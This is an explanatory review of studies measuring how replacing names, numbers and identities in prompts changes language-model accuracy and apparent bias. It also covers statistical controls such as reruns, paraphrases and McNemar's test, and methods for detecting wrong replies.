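The advantage of realistic surrogates is less clear when the task requires exact answers. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,427 questions about financial complaints, hospital notes and police reports. Each question needs both a table entry and a free-text account. The researchers compared records containing redactions with versions in which the gaps were filled with plausible content, which for some police reports could be the original text. Filling the gaps helped some combinations of model and method and hurt others. The researchers suggest that redaction sometimes hides evidence the model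 needs and sometimes removes a distraction. The task was hard, and no combination scored above 48.6 out of 100 in the main test. Anyone choosing between surrogates and placeholders for work like this would do better to try both on a sample of their own questions than to rely on a general ranking.

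## How often replaced names and numbers lead to wrong answers

Even careful replacements usually cause recent models to get a few more questions wrong in every hundred. The number depends on the kind of question and on whether names or numbers change, and it is far higher for some models than for others.

### Documents with every entity replaced

The best evidence on documents comes from *MemoReason*. Tighidet and colleagues compared each model's score on the 1,200 original questions with its average score on ten versions of each question with the entities replaced.

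| Model | Correct, original | Correct, replaced | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 1.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 1.36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.11 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.06 |
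| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 1.09 |

The last column compares how often the model was wrong:

*error ratio = (1 − accuracy after replacement) ÷ (1 − accuracy before replacement)*

Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by only 3.37 percentage points, but its error rate rose 1.78-fold, from 4.33% to 7.70%. A small drop also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is accurate. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by just 1.37 points, but it had already got more than a fifth of the original questions wrong.

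Replacement also turns some wrong answers into right ones. When Sonnet had answered the original question correctly, it got 5.5% of the replaced versions wrong. Of the replaced versions it answered correctly, 2.1% came from questions it had originally got wrong. The first rate was higher than the second for all nine models, though for Gemma and Llama the difference could be due to chance.

The gap may arise because familiar entities help the model, for instance by letting it recall a fact it has misread, or because invented ones hinder it. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, so the model may never have worked out some of the "lost" answers from the text.

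### Which questions suffer most

The overall scores understate the effect on some questions. In a third of the questions, the answer stays the same after replacement, and another third call for a refusal. On reasoning questions whose answers change, the nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

Tighidet and colleagues divided these questions into arithmetic, temporal (dates, ages and durations) and inference (other kinds of reasoning). Inference questions had the largest drop in eight of the nine models, with losses from 7.4 to 15.7 points. Losses on arithmetic questions were between 1.4 and 7.2 points. The researchers didn't test why, but they plausibly suggest that arithmetic questions follow patterns that appear many times in training data, while inference questions vary more.

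All nine models also scored lower on questions that only required finding an answer stated in the document. The drops ranged from 1.9 to 9.3 points, and six were larger than chance would explain.

The results were less consistent for reasoning questions whose answers stay the same. Score changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a clear drop. To find out whether names or numbers were responsible, the researchers changed one kind at a time and tested three models on 400 questions with unchanging answers, including some that only required finding a fact. OLMo-3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed, and Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.5 when only the numbers and dates changed. The remaining effects were too small to distinguish from chance. It is unsafe to assume that either kind of change is harmless for an untested model.

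Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each document's real names appeared in the searchable training data of OLMo-3 7B Think. They found no clear link between that count and the loss of accuracy.

### Partly replaced documents

Replacing only some of the entities can be slightly worse than replacing them all. Tighidet and colleagues tested seven models, replacing randomly chosen entities with invented ones. Accuracy was usually lowest when 50% to 80% of the entities were replaced. Sonnet's lowest accuracy was 91.88%, at 80% replacement, and it rose by 0.42 points when all the entities were replaced. Five other models recovered by up to 0.87 points, and one barely changed.

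These recoveries are too small to prove much on their own, but they fit the idea of a conflict with memory, because a half-replaced document contains false statements about people and places the model still recognises. A privacy tool that misses some names produces a similar mixture of real and replaced names.

### More reasoning helps both versions

Extra reasoning raised GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy but did not close the gap between original and replaced documents. Going from low to medium reasoning effort raised accuracy from 90.75% to 94.25% on the original documents and from 87.65% to 89.90% on the replaced ones. Going from medium to high lowered both by about 1.6 points. The gap was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high, a difference that could be due to chance.

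On reasoning questions, the OLMo model trained to think before answering scored 15.0 points higher than the other OLMo model on the original documents and 12.6 points higher on those with replaced names and numbers. Extra reasoning should therefore reduce wrong answers overall, but there may still be a gap in accuracy between the original and altered documents.

### Why so few answers revert to the original

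The low rates of reverted answers in *MemoReason*, from 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions, appear to be averages across questions rather than shares of all wrong answers. Tighidet and colleagues describe this method for a follow-up test, where they calculated a rate for each question and then averaged the rates, counting questions without errors as zero. The main results appear to use the same method, because six models have a rate of exactly 1.0% on questions that only required finding a fact, with between 41 and 80 wrong answers each, and even one answer out of 80 would be 1.25%. If the main results do use it, Sonnet's 2.0% across 300 reasoning questions could represent 6 to 60 of its 325 wrong answers, depending on how many of a question's ten versions it got wrong, so reverted answers would still be a small minority (2% to 18%).

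Models often give the famous solution to a puzzle even when the puzzle has been altered. Nobody has tested altered puzzles and questions like those in *MemoReason* under the same conditions, so any explanation of the difference in results is an inference. The most likely explanation is that a famous puzzle has a well-known answer the model can repeat, while the *MemoReason* questions were new. A model may know when two events in a country's history took place without ever having seen the number of years between them, so it may have no stored answer to repeat.

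The instructions probably matter too. The *MemoReason* prompt told models to use only the document, and such instructions can greatly reduce the use of remembered facts. The scoring also differs, since *MemoReason* counted only repeats of the original answer, while the riddle researchers counted any attempt to find a trick.

A third possible explanation is that the invented names no longer trigger the model's recall of the real facts. Tighidet and colleagues checked this by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. In the four models they tested, the rate of reverted answers rose by less than one percentage point, to between 1.95% and 3.22%, so the missing names explain little of the difference. A better test of the first explanation would be to alter a document and then ask the question people usually ask about its subject.

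### Names and numbers in word problems

School mathematics has a longer record of such tests. In 2024, researchers at Apple introduced GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 problems from a popular set called GSM8K into templates. One of them reads roughly like this:

> Sophia can peel 6 shrimps a minute and sauté 30 shrimps in 10 minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté 90 shrimps?

The answer is 90 ÷ 6 + (90 ÷ 30) × 10 = 45 minutes. A program can change the name, the food and all four numbers, then calculate the new answer from the same formula. It accepts only numbers that divide evenly.

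*Reasoning, Code, or Both* (Kutakh, 2026) reports differences of up to 15% between scores on the original problems and on these versions. The result attracted attention because the steps needed to solve each problem hadn't changed. Still, some of the smaller drops could be sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, its score on 100 randomly chosen problems has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100), or 2.2 points, so a score from 91% to 99% would be unremarkable. Generating more versions of each problem doesn't remove the uncertainty in the score on the 100 originals.

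#### A newer model on the same problems

Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the changed versions. It solved 18 problems (1.8%) only in the original version and 5 (0.5%) only in the changed version.

Letting the model write and run code didn't help. One such method lost 1.7 points and another lost 1.4, though the differences between methods could be due to chance. Code prevents calculation errors but doesn't correct a wrong plan. One problem, about corn and cannoli, appeared in 11 versions with different details. Both code methods failed on 9 of them, while ordinary reasoning failed on 2.

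Because of those repeats, the 1,000 pairs also contain far fewer than 1,000 independent problems, so a few awkward templates could account for much of the 1.8%.

#### Other languages

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) extended the method to nine languages and tested 18 models. They wrote templates for 248 problems, made five versions of each, and changed names and numbers separately. The table compares English with Igbo, a Nigerian language with much less training text.

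| Model | English: original | New names | New numbers | Igbo: original | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 92.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 95.0% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 94.7% | 81.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 58.5% |

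Replacing names lowered these models' scores by less than 2 points in either language, and two of the models scored slightly higher in Igbo with the new names. The replacements may have made some problems more natural, because native speakers chose names that suit each language. In Swahili, for example, "Carla" could become "Zainabu".

Replacing numbers lowered scores much more. Four of the five models lost more points in Igbo than in English, but the pattern doesn't hold for every model and language. GPT-4.1 lost 14.9 points in English and only 10.4 in Twi, a Ghanaian language. But its original score in Twi was 41.9%, so it lost about a quarter of that score, compared with 15% in English.

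Many of the errors seem to have been arithmetic mistakes. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the mistakes on problems with new numbers, it found arithmetic errors in 14.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's English answers and misunderstandings of the language in 0.8%. In Twi, it found arithmetic errors in 10.8% of answers and misunderstandings of the language in 39.2%. If the new numbers are harder to calculate with than the old ones, part of the drop in accuracy comes from harder arithmetic rather than from the problems being unfamiliar.

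Newer models' scores fell less. Averaged over all nine languages, new numbers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 12.7 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 4.4. Both models might do better in ordinary use, because the tests ran with extended thinking off where possible and at the minimum setting elsewhere.

#### Searching for the hardest version

Most of these tests choose replacements at random. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the versions most likely to make a model fail. They first recorded the model's internal activity on 200 correctly answered versions of a problem. They then measured how far its activity on a new version departed from that pattern:

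*difficulty = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)*

Here h is the model's average activity while it writes the new response, μ is the mean of that activity over the correct responses, and Σ describes how that activity normally varies. A large value means the response is unlike the correct ones. The search changes one name, number or other detail at a time, keeps the 16 most difficult versions it has found, and repeats this 15 times.

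On GSM-Symbolic problems, Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy fell by 2.2% on random versions and by 9.0% on versions found by the search. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 9.7% and 17.6%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most resistant, with a drop of 2.3% even on the versions found by the search.

The higher figures don't predict how often an ordinary replacement will cause a wrong answer, because the search is designed to find failures. But someone who uses a template thousands of times will encounter some of those difficult versions, which a small random sample could easily miss. All the models that Mondorf and colleagues tested date from 2024, so current models may make fewer of these errors.

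#### Rewording everything except the numbers

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) kept the numbers in 130 high-school problems and rewrote the rest, including names, settings and the letters used for unknowns. It tested 34 models on 520 rewritten versions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.69% to 96.92%, a tiny drop equivalent to missing one more of the original problems. OpenMath-Nemotron 1.5B fell from 75.36% to 63.84%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did very slightly better on the new versions.

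Because the wording changed along with the names, these drops don't measure the effect of entity replacement alone. Some of the new problems may also be faulty. In the main example, two dog walkers have 16 and 12 dogs, and the question considers moving *x* dogs from the second walker to the first. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives *y* signed copies to Alice. The question is then about the ratio of her first editions to his signed copies. Signed copies don't add to her first editions, so the equation is different. Read literally, the new question has the answer 8, but the answer key still gives the original answer, 5, so a careful model would be marked wrong.

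### The same thing under another name

Sometimes a replacement changes only a thing's name. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, so a question about how the drug lowers a fever should get the same answer under either name. This makes errors easy to spot, because any real difference between the two answers needs an explanation.

Replacing a name can change the answer without any fault in the model. "Paracetamol" is the usual name in Britain and "acetaminophen" in the United States, so swapping them in a question about dosage may lead the model to follow a different country's advice. Brand names need more care because some products sold under the Tylenol brand contain other drugs as well as acetaminophen. If the question asks for the generic name of Tylenol, replacing the brand with "acetaminophen" reveals the answer.

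Changing *x* to *y* in an equation, or Sophia to Claire in a word problem, also changes only the name. But the low error rates for new names in word problems are a poor guide to error rates for drug names. The problem contains everything the model needs to know about Sophia, whereas the model has to recall facts about a drug from its name. If it learned more about the drug under one name than the other, its answers could differ between the two.

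### How long a measured rate stays true

Published rates go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each result and compared the size of the effect in September 2026 with the original. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

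By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted, and 6% had grown stronger. Most had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. In 2023, for example, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare, though some models still produced them.

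Invented software packages and false claims about specialised subjects were among the problems that had weakened but not disappeared. Old rates for these errors are therefore probably too high for current models, but the problem is not solved. Even a finding classed as expired can remain strong in an individual model, because the classification depends on the trend across all models.

The losses from entity replacement may not shrink at the same pace on every test. New numbers hurt recent models less in *MGSM-Pro*, but in *MemoReason* the most accurate model had one of the larger gaps. Sonnet 4.6 is also older than the Sonnet 5.5 in Queen and Zou's tests. Someone who needs a rate for a particular model should rerun the test on it and use the published figures to decide how many questions to include, because detecting a drop of 1 or 2 points takes far more questions than detecting one of 15.

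The table lists the main rates. Drops are in percentage points except in the rows for GSM-Symbolic and for Mondorf and colleagues, which use the percentages reported in the papers.

| Study | What was replaced | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighidet and colleagues | All names, numbers and dates in a document | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Errors rose from 4.3% to 7.7% |
| Tighidet and colleagues | The same, for reasoning questions whose answers change | Nine models | Drop of 6.5 to 8.1 |
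| GSM-Symbolic, as described by Kutakh | Names and numbers in word problems | Models available in 2024 | Differences of up to 15% |
| Kutakh | Names and numbers in word problems | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Drop of 1.3; 1.8% newly wrong, 0.5% newly right |
| Xu and colleagues | Names only, in English | Five models shown above | Drop of 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Numbers only, in English | Five models shown above | Drop of 2.9 to 14.9 |
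| Xu and colleagues | Numbers only, in Igbo | Five models shown above | Drop of 7.8 to 20.5 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | Names, numbers and other details | Qwen 2.5 72B | Drop of 2.2% at random, 9.0% after a search |
| Kirtane and colleagues | All wording except the numbers | GPT-5 | Drop of 0.8 |
| Kirtane and colleagues | All wording except the numbers | OpenMath-Nemotron 1.5B | Drop of 11.5 |

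## How to separate the effect of a replacement from ordinary variation

A changed answer doesn't prove that the replacement caused the change. Suppose a model rates an emergency patient named Emily at urgency level 2, then rates the same patient at level 3 when the name is Greg. The name may be the reason, but the model might also have answered 3 if it had received the first prompt again, or if someone had reworded a sentence without changing its meaning.

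Repeated answers differ because a model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token. Even then the answer can change, because rounding differences on the server can alter which token is most probable. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, sent 500 patient descriptions to Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature zero. Of the 499 valid pairs, 2 (0.4%) got different urgency levels. The rate at which answers change when the prompt stays the same is called the *noise floor*. With only two changes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%.

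Other models and tasks can vary much more. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites one study in which the noise floors of six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% on clinical decisions, and another in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs that were supposed to be deterministic. A noise floor measured on one model or task is therefore of little use for another.

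### Three controls

Each of these controls tests a different explanation for a changed answer:

1. *Rerun the original prompt.* Any change comes from randomness.
2. *Paraphrase the original prompt.* Any extra change comes from sensitivity to wording.
3. *Replace an entity that should not matter.* In a test of gender bias, for example, this could mean replacing one woman's name with another's.

The triage study used the first control and, for two models, the third. Swapping the patient's gender and first name changed the urgency level in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model, well above the noise floor of 0.4%. But when the researchers replaced the patient's name with another of the same gender and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha, 9.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers changed, compared with 12.0% when both name and gender changed. Most of that 12.0% is therefore poor evidence of gender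 bias. Gemini changed 18.5% of its answers after a same-group name swap and 11.7% after the full swap, but the two tests used different hosting services, which may explain some of the difference.

A paraphrase should change about as much text as the replacement does. If the replacement changes one word, the paraphrase should also change one word, such as "somewhat" to "fairly". In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of paraphrase size on Llama 3.1 8B, using a question about whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

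Tests of replacements and reruns of the unchanged prompt also have to handle random choices the same way. Many systems accept a *seed*, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. In the pain study, changing the patient's identity while keeping the same seed flipped 5.7% of Gemma 3 12B's decisions about strong opioids, while rerunning an unchanged prompt with a new seed flipped 17.9%. The lower rate doesn't show that changing the identity made the model more consistent, because only the reruns used new seeds. When the changed identities also got new seeds, the rate was 19.3%, close to the noise floor of 17.9%.

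### Testing a replacement against a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues point out that every replacement changes both the fact of interest and the words that express it. They therefore ask whether the replacement changes answers more than a paraphrase that alters the wording by a similar amount.

The first test used 919 medical diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter. One version of each question swapped all the gendered words, and another had a sentence paraphrased by GPT-5.2.

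| Model | Changed by gender swap | Changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The p-value is the chance of an excess at least this large if the gender swap had no more effect than the paraphrase. Without the paraphrases for comparison, one could easily conclude that gender affects about one in seven of the smaller model's diagnoses. The larger model seems slightly more sensitive to gender than to rewording, by 1.4 percentage points.

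#### Measures and tests

The percentages above are *flip rates*, the share of prompts for which the final answer changes. A flip rate misses smaller shifts. If the model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes". To detect such shifts, Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities before and after the change, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)*

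*KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) ÷ Q(k)]*

The sum is over the possible answers, k. JSD is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when they have nothing in common. The fall from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of about 0.02. The researchers also used KL on its own, as well as mutual information and the phi coefficient, which measure how well the answers before and after the change agree.

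For JSD and KL, the researchers subtracted the paraphrase's effect from the replacement's effect on each prompt, then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. The other measures give only one value for the whole set of prompts, so the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from the prompts, keeping each prompt's replaced and paraphrased versions together, and counted the samples in which the replacement's effect was no larger than the paraphrase's.

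None of these measures shows whether a replacement favours one group. For that, Yang and colleagues used a regression:

*change in preference = β × direction of swap + error*

The direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, so β shows which way the answers move and by how much. JSD, KL and the regression need the model's probabilities, which some commercial models, including Claude, don't provide.

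#### Results from earlier bias studies

The researchers then repeated part of MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and writing style affect models' medical advice. They gave two Llama 3.1 models 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, and changed the descriptions by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, or making the writing more hesitant or more colourful. After allowing for the number of tests, only 5 of 120 found a larger effect than that of paraphrasing. All five involved colourful writing and the smaller model.

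Rerunning the prompts would have been too weak a control. Of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 differed from the original by more than random variation, but only 2 of those also differed by more than the paraphrase did. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop from 14 to 2.

Yang and colleagues also repeated Q-Pain, an older study of racial bias in pain treatment, with its original model, GPT-2 Large. They compared eight groups of patients in 28 pairs and found five significant differences. In four of the five, paraphrasing the description also had a significant effect. This weakens the case for racial bias but doesn't rule it out, because the difference between groups could still be larger than the effect of paraphrasing, and three of the five differences disadvantaged Asian men. A separate comparison of Asian and white men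 found no disadvantage beyond the effect of paraphrasing, but that pair wasn't among the five.

The method can detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller Llama's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. It can miss weak effects, partly because 100 descriptions is a small sample and partly because a paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly and flip some answers itself. A replacement that flips no more answers than a paraphrase may therefore still have a small effect.

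### A worked example with 500 prompts

Suppose you take 500 prompts and make two versions of each, one that replaces an entity that shouldn't affect the answer and one that only paraphrases the original. The replacement changes 60 answers and the paraphrase changes 50.

| | Paraphrase flips the answer | Paraphrase does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement flips the answer | 25 | 35 | 60 |
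| Replacement does not | 25 | 415 | 440 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the prompts on which the two changes disagree: the 35 that flip only under replacement and the 25 that flip only under paraphrase. If both changes were equally disruptive, these 60 prompts should split about evenly. The test measures how uneven the split is:

*(35 − 25)² ÷ (35 + 25) = 100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67*

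The p-value is about 0.20, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. This is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the excess is not established, but it isn't ruled out either. The replacement flips 2 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 5 points. If the true rates were those in the table, you would need about 2,350 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

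The test treats each prompt as independent, so ten versions of one template shouldn't count as ten prompts. A significant result would apply only to the set as a whole and wouldn't show which of the 60 answers changed because of the entity.

### What controlled name-swap audits find

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used a large name-swap audit to check an earlier finding about requests for charitable aid. The earlier study had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

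Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main analysis before collecting data. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and had five models rate each application from 1 to 5, accept or reject it, and rank applications in groups of four. They planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones and women's names against men's. Even if names had no effect, one or two of the 36 would probably look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none was significant.

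The largest hint of an effect in hiring was a rating advantage of 0.047 points for Black names, about half the advantage in the charity study. To find out how small an effect they could detect, the researchers added artificial disparities to some of the triage rankings. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. With extra data, they ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names in hiring as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but they couldn't rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

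The audit's design affected the results at least as much as the names did. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings. A side test with reworded instructions paired Black names with weaker applications, which made those names seem to score 0.32 points lower. On the same applications, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points. Pairing every name with every application prevents this mistake.

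The pain study reached a similar result with 24 setups of 17 models. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patient identities was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Changing the identity typically flipped answers only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt.

Its results also show the risk of using one name per group. Gemma 3 12B gave its lowest average pain rating to a white man called Greg Baker. Patients from the other groups scored on average 0.13 points higher than him, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, another white man. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the study, the model might have seemed to rate white men's pain lower than everyone else's.

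A version of the prompt with no name can show whether including any name changes the response. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared elite-associated Chilean surnames with common and rare ones. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications with a surname lower than those without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Comparing only elite and common surnames would have shown a gap of about 0.6 points and missed the larger effect of including a surname.

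### Effects that remain

Some differences persist, especially when researchers consider the direction of the changes as well as their number. Random variation should move answers about equally in both directions. In the triage study, however, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the female version of a patient 2.15 times as often as to the male version. For chest pain, the count was 91 to 10. Changing only the gender words still gave a ratio of 1.57, while swapping names within the same gender gave 1.02, so a general sensitivity to names doesn't explain the imbalance. The study had no paraphrase control, but harmless rewording seems unlikely to consistently disadvantage women.

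Yang and colleagues found an effect that exceeded their paraphrase control. They asked two Qwen3 models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female made "professor" less likely in both models (β about −0.5). The direction was statistically very clear, but the shift was small compared with the models' usual confidence, and the gender swap flipped under 1% more answers than the paraphrase.

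In the pain study, six differences remained significant after a less strict correction within individual model setups. In all six, Black patients got slightly higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids than white men. The differences appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race.

The most persistent effects therefore come from explicit words such as "female" or "Black", and the evidence that names alone have an effect is weaker. A name may be too weak a signal for some models, so an audit that changes only names can't show that a model is unbiased.

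### When the swap changes the facts

All these controls assume that the replacement doesn't change the right answer. If it does, a good model should change more answers after the replacement than after a paraphrase, and the comparison will make its correct answers look like bias.

Public figures are especially likely to cause this problem. Suppose someone tests for sex bias by asking "How successful was Serena Williams at the French Open?" and then replacing her name with Roger Federer's. Williams won the singles title three times and Federer won it once, so the answer about Williams should be more favourable. An audit that compared only the praise in the two replies would report a bias towards women, even if both replies were accurate.

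The effect of swapping professional credentials can be harder to judge. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found that trivial edits, such as changes in punctuation, flipped about 5% of models' decisions. Swapping names and other signs of identity flipped only 2.2%, but swapping credentials in financial questions flipped 22.6%. They count this as bias, but in one example the swap replaces JP Morgan's top analyst with a retail investor blog. The company's figures stay the same, which is a reason to give the same advice, but a reader could reasonably trust the analyst's judgement more.

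In medicine, a patient's sex can change the correct diagnosis. Young and Matthews left pregnancy, prostate and similar cases out of their triage comparisons, and Yang and colleagues removed questions in which gender was clinically relevant. Yang and colleagues also note that relying on demographic details is sometimes appropriate and their method measures only how sensitive a model is to those details.

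For private individuals, an auditor can use invented people and put every relevant fact in the prompt. For public figures, it is better to look up the correct answer for each person and compare how often the model gets it right. If a model answers correctly about Williams 95% of the time and about Federer 80% of the time, the gap is worth investigating, though it could come from the information the model has about each player rather than their sex. Testing many men and women with similar careers would help separate these explanations.

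## How to detect a bad response from its text

Controls show whether a replacement changes more answers than chance or rewording would, but they don't identify which replies went wrong. Several checks can do this using only the prompts and replies. Searching for names takes the least compute, and asking the model the same question many times takes the most.

### Searching for the names

Suppose the original question asks who wrote *Jane Eyre* and the replaced one asks who wrote *Wuthering Heights*. It is better to search each reply for the expected answers, here the two authors, as well as the titles. The titles alone don't help much, because a good answer may contain neither, and a model that restates the question will include the new title even if it then gives the old answer.

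| "Charlotte Brontë" | "Emily Brontë" | What this suggests | A reply that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | A correctly adapted answer | "Emily Brontë, who also wrote *Villette*." (Charlotte wrote *Villette*.) |
| Present | Absent | A reverted answer | "Not Charlotte Brontë, but I don't know who did." |
| Present | Present | A comparison, a correction or a muddle | "Emily Brontë, the sister of Charlotte Brontë." |
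| Absent | Absent | An invented fact, a refusal or an off-topic answer | "Ellis Bell." (This was Emily's pen name.) |

The last example would pass if the search included aliases. These should include pen names, initials, abbreviations and spellings without accents, such as "Bronte". Searching for the surname alone wouldn't work here because both authors share it. The search should also match only whole words and numbers, since "Java" is part of "JavaScript" and 41 is part of 1841.

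Every row has exceptions, so the search is better for sorting replies than for judging them. Someone with little time could read all the replies that contain the original answer and only a sample of the rest.

### Checking each claim

Because a search for names can't show whether the rest of the reply is true, a person or a model has to split the reply into separate claims and compare each with a source. For example, a model might answer the question about *The Macdermots of Ballycloran* with "Anthony Trollope wrote it while working for the Post Office in Ireland, and it sold well." If the source names Trollope as the author, reports poor sales and doesn't mention his job, it supports the claim about authorship, contradicts the claim about sales, and neither supports nor contradicts the claim about the Post Office.

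*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instructs its judge model not to count a claim as a hallucination merely because the reference answer lacks it. The claim must contradict the reference or itself, or get a specific detail wrong, such as a name or date. This rule is sensible for open questions, where many unsupported claims turn out to be true, but too lenient if the prompt told the answering model to use only a supplied document. In that case the judge should check the claims against that document, even if someone has altered it.

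Models can do this checking, but many do it badly from memory. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models accurate texts and texts with planted errors. Some errors were entity replacements. In one passage, for example, Samsung's televisions ran LG's webOS instead of Tizen. The table shows results for six of the models on English texts.

| Model | Detecting whether a text has an error | Locating the error | Correcting the errors it located |
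|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 60.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 25.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8% | 25.4% | 15.0% |

The first column gives half credit for "uncertain", so a model that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%. The second column is an F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the errors and flags little else.

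The models also assessed 500 English descriptions of things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of them, and its recall, the share of invented things it caught, was only 53.4%. Recall could be that high only if "uncertain" answers also earn credit. If they earn half credit, the model never classified an invented thing as real. Qwen3 8B had a recall of 95.9%, but its score on the mixed texts was close to guessing, so it may simply flag most texts.

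Web search results improved the scores of five Qwen3 models, generally more than extra thinking did. A checker should therefore have a source to consult, although weaker models sometimes used the results poorly.

### Asking which question the reply answers

A reply can be off topic even if every claim in it is true. One way to test relevance is to give a judge model only the reply, have it generate the question that the reply answers, and compare that question with the user's. If the user asked about the main exports of Java and the judge model generates "How do I export a package in Java?", the reply is off topic.

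Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, automated this idea to look for false answers. They gave a model some examples in reverse order, each with the answer before the question, then added the reply and had the model reconstruct its question five times. An embedding model turned each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers calculated:

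*similarity = average cosine similarity between the original question and each reconstruction*

The method counted a reply as a hallucination if its similarity fell below a set threshold. In one test, Llama 2 7B gave the wrong cast for 87% of films. The best version reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

This method works well for film casts because a wrong list of actors points to a different film. It works less well for a bare name like "Charlotte Brontë", which could answer hundreds of questions. A false answer written as a full sentence can also pass, since "Charlotte Brontë wrote *Wuthering Heights*" is wrong but still points to the right question. A relevance check therefore can't replace a check of the claims.

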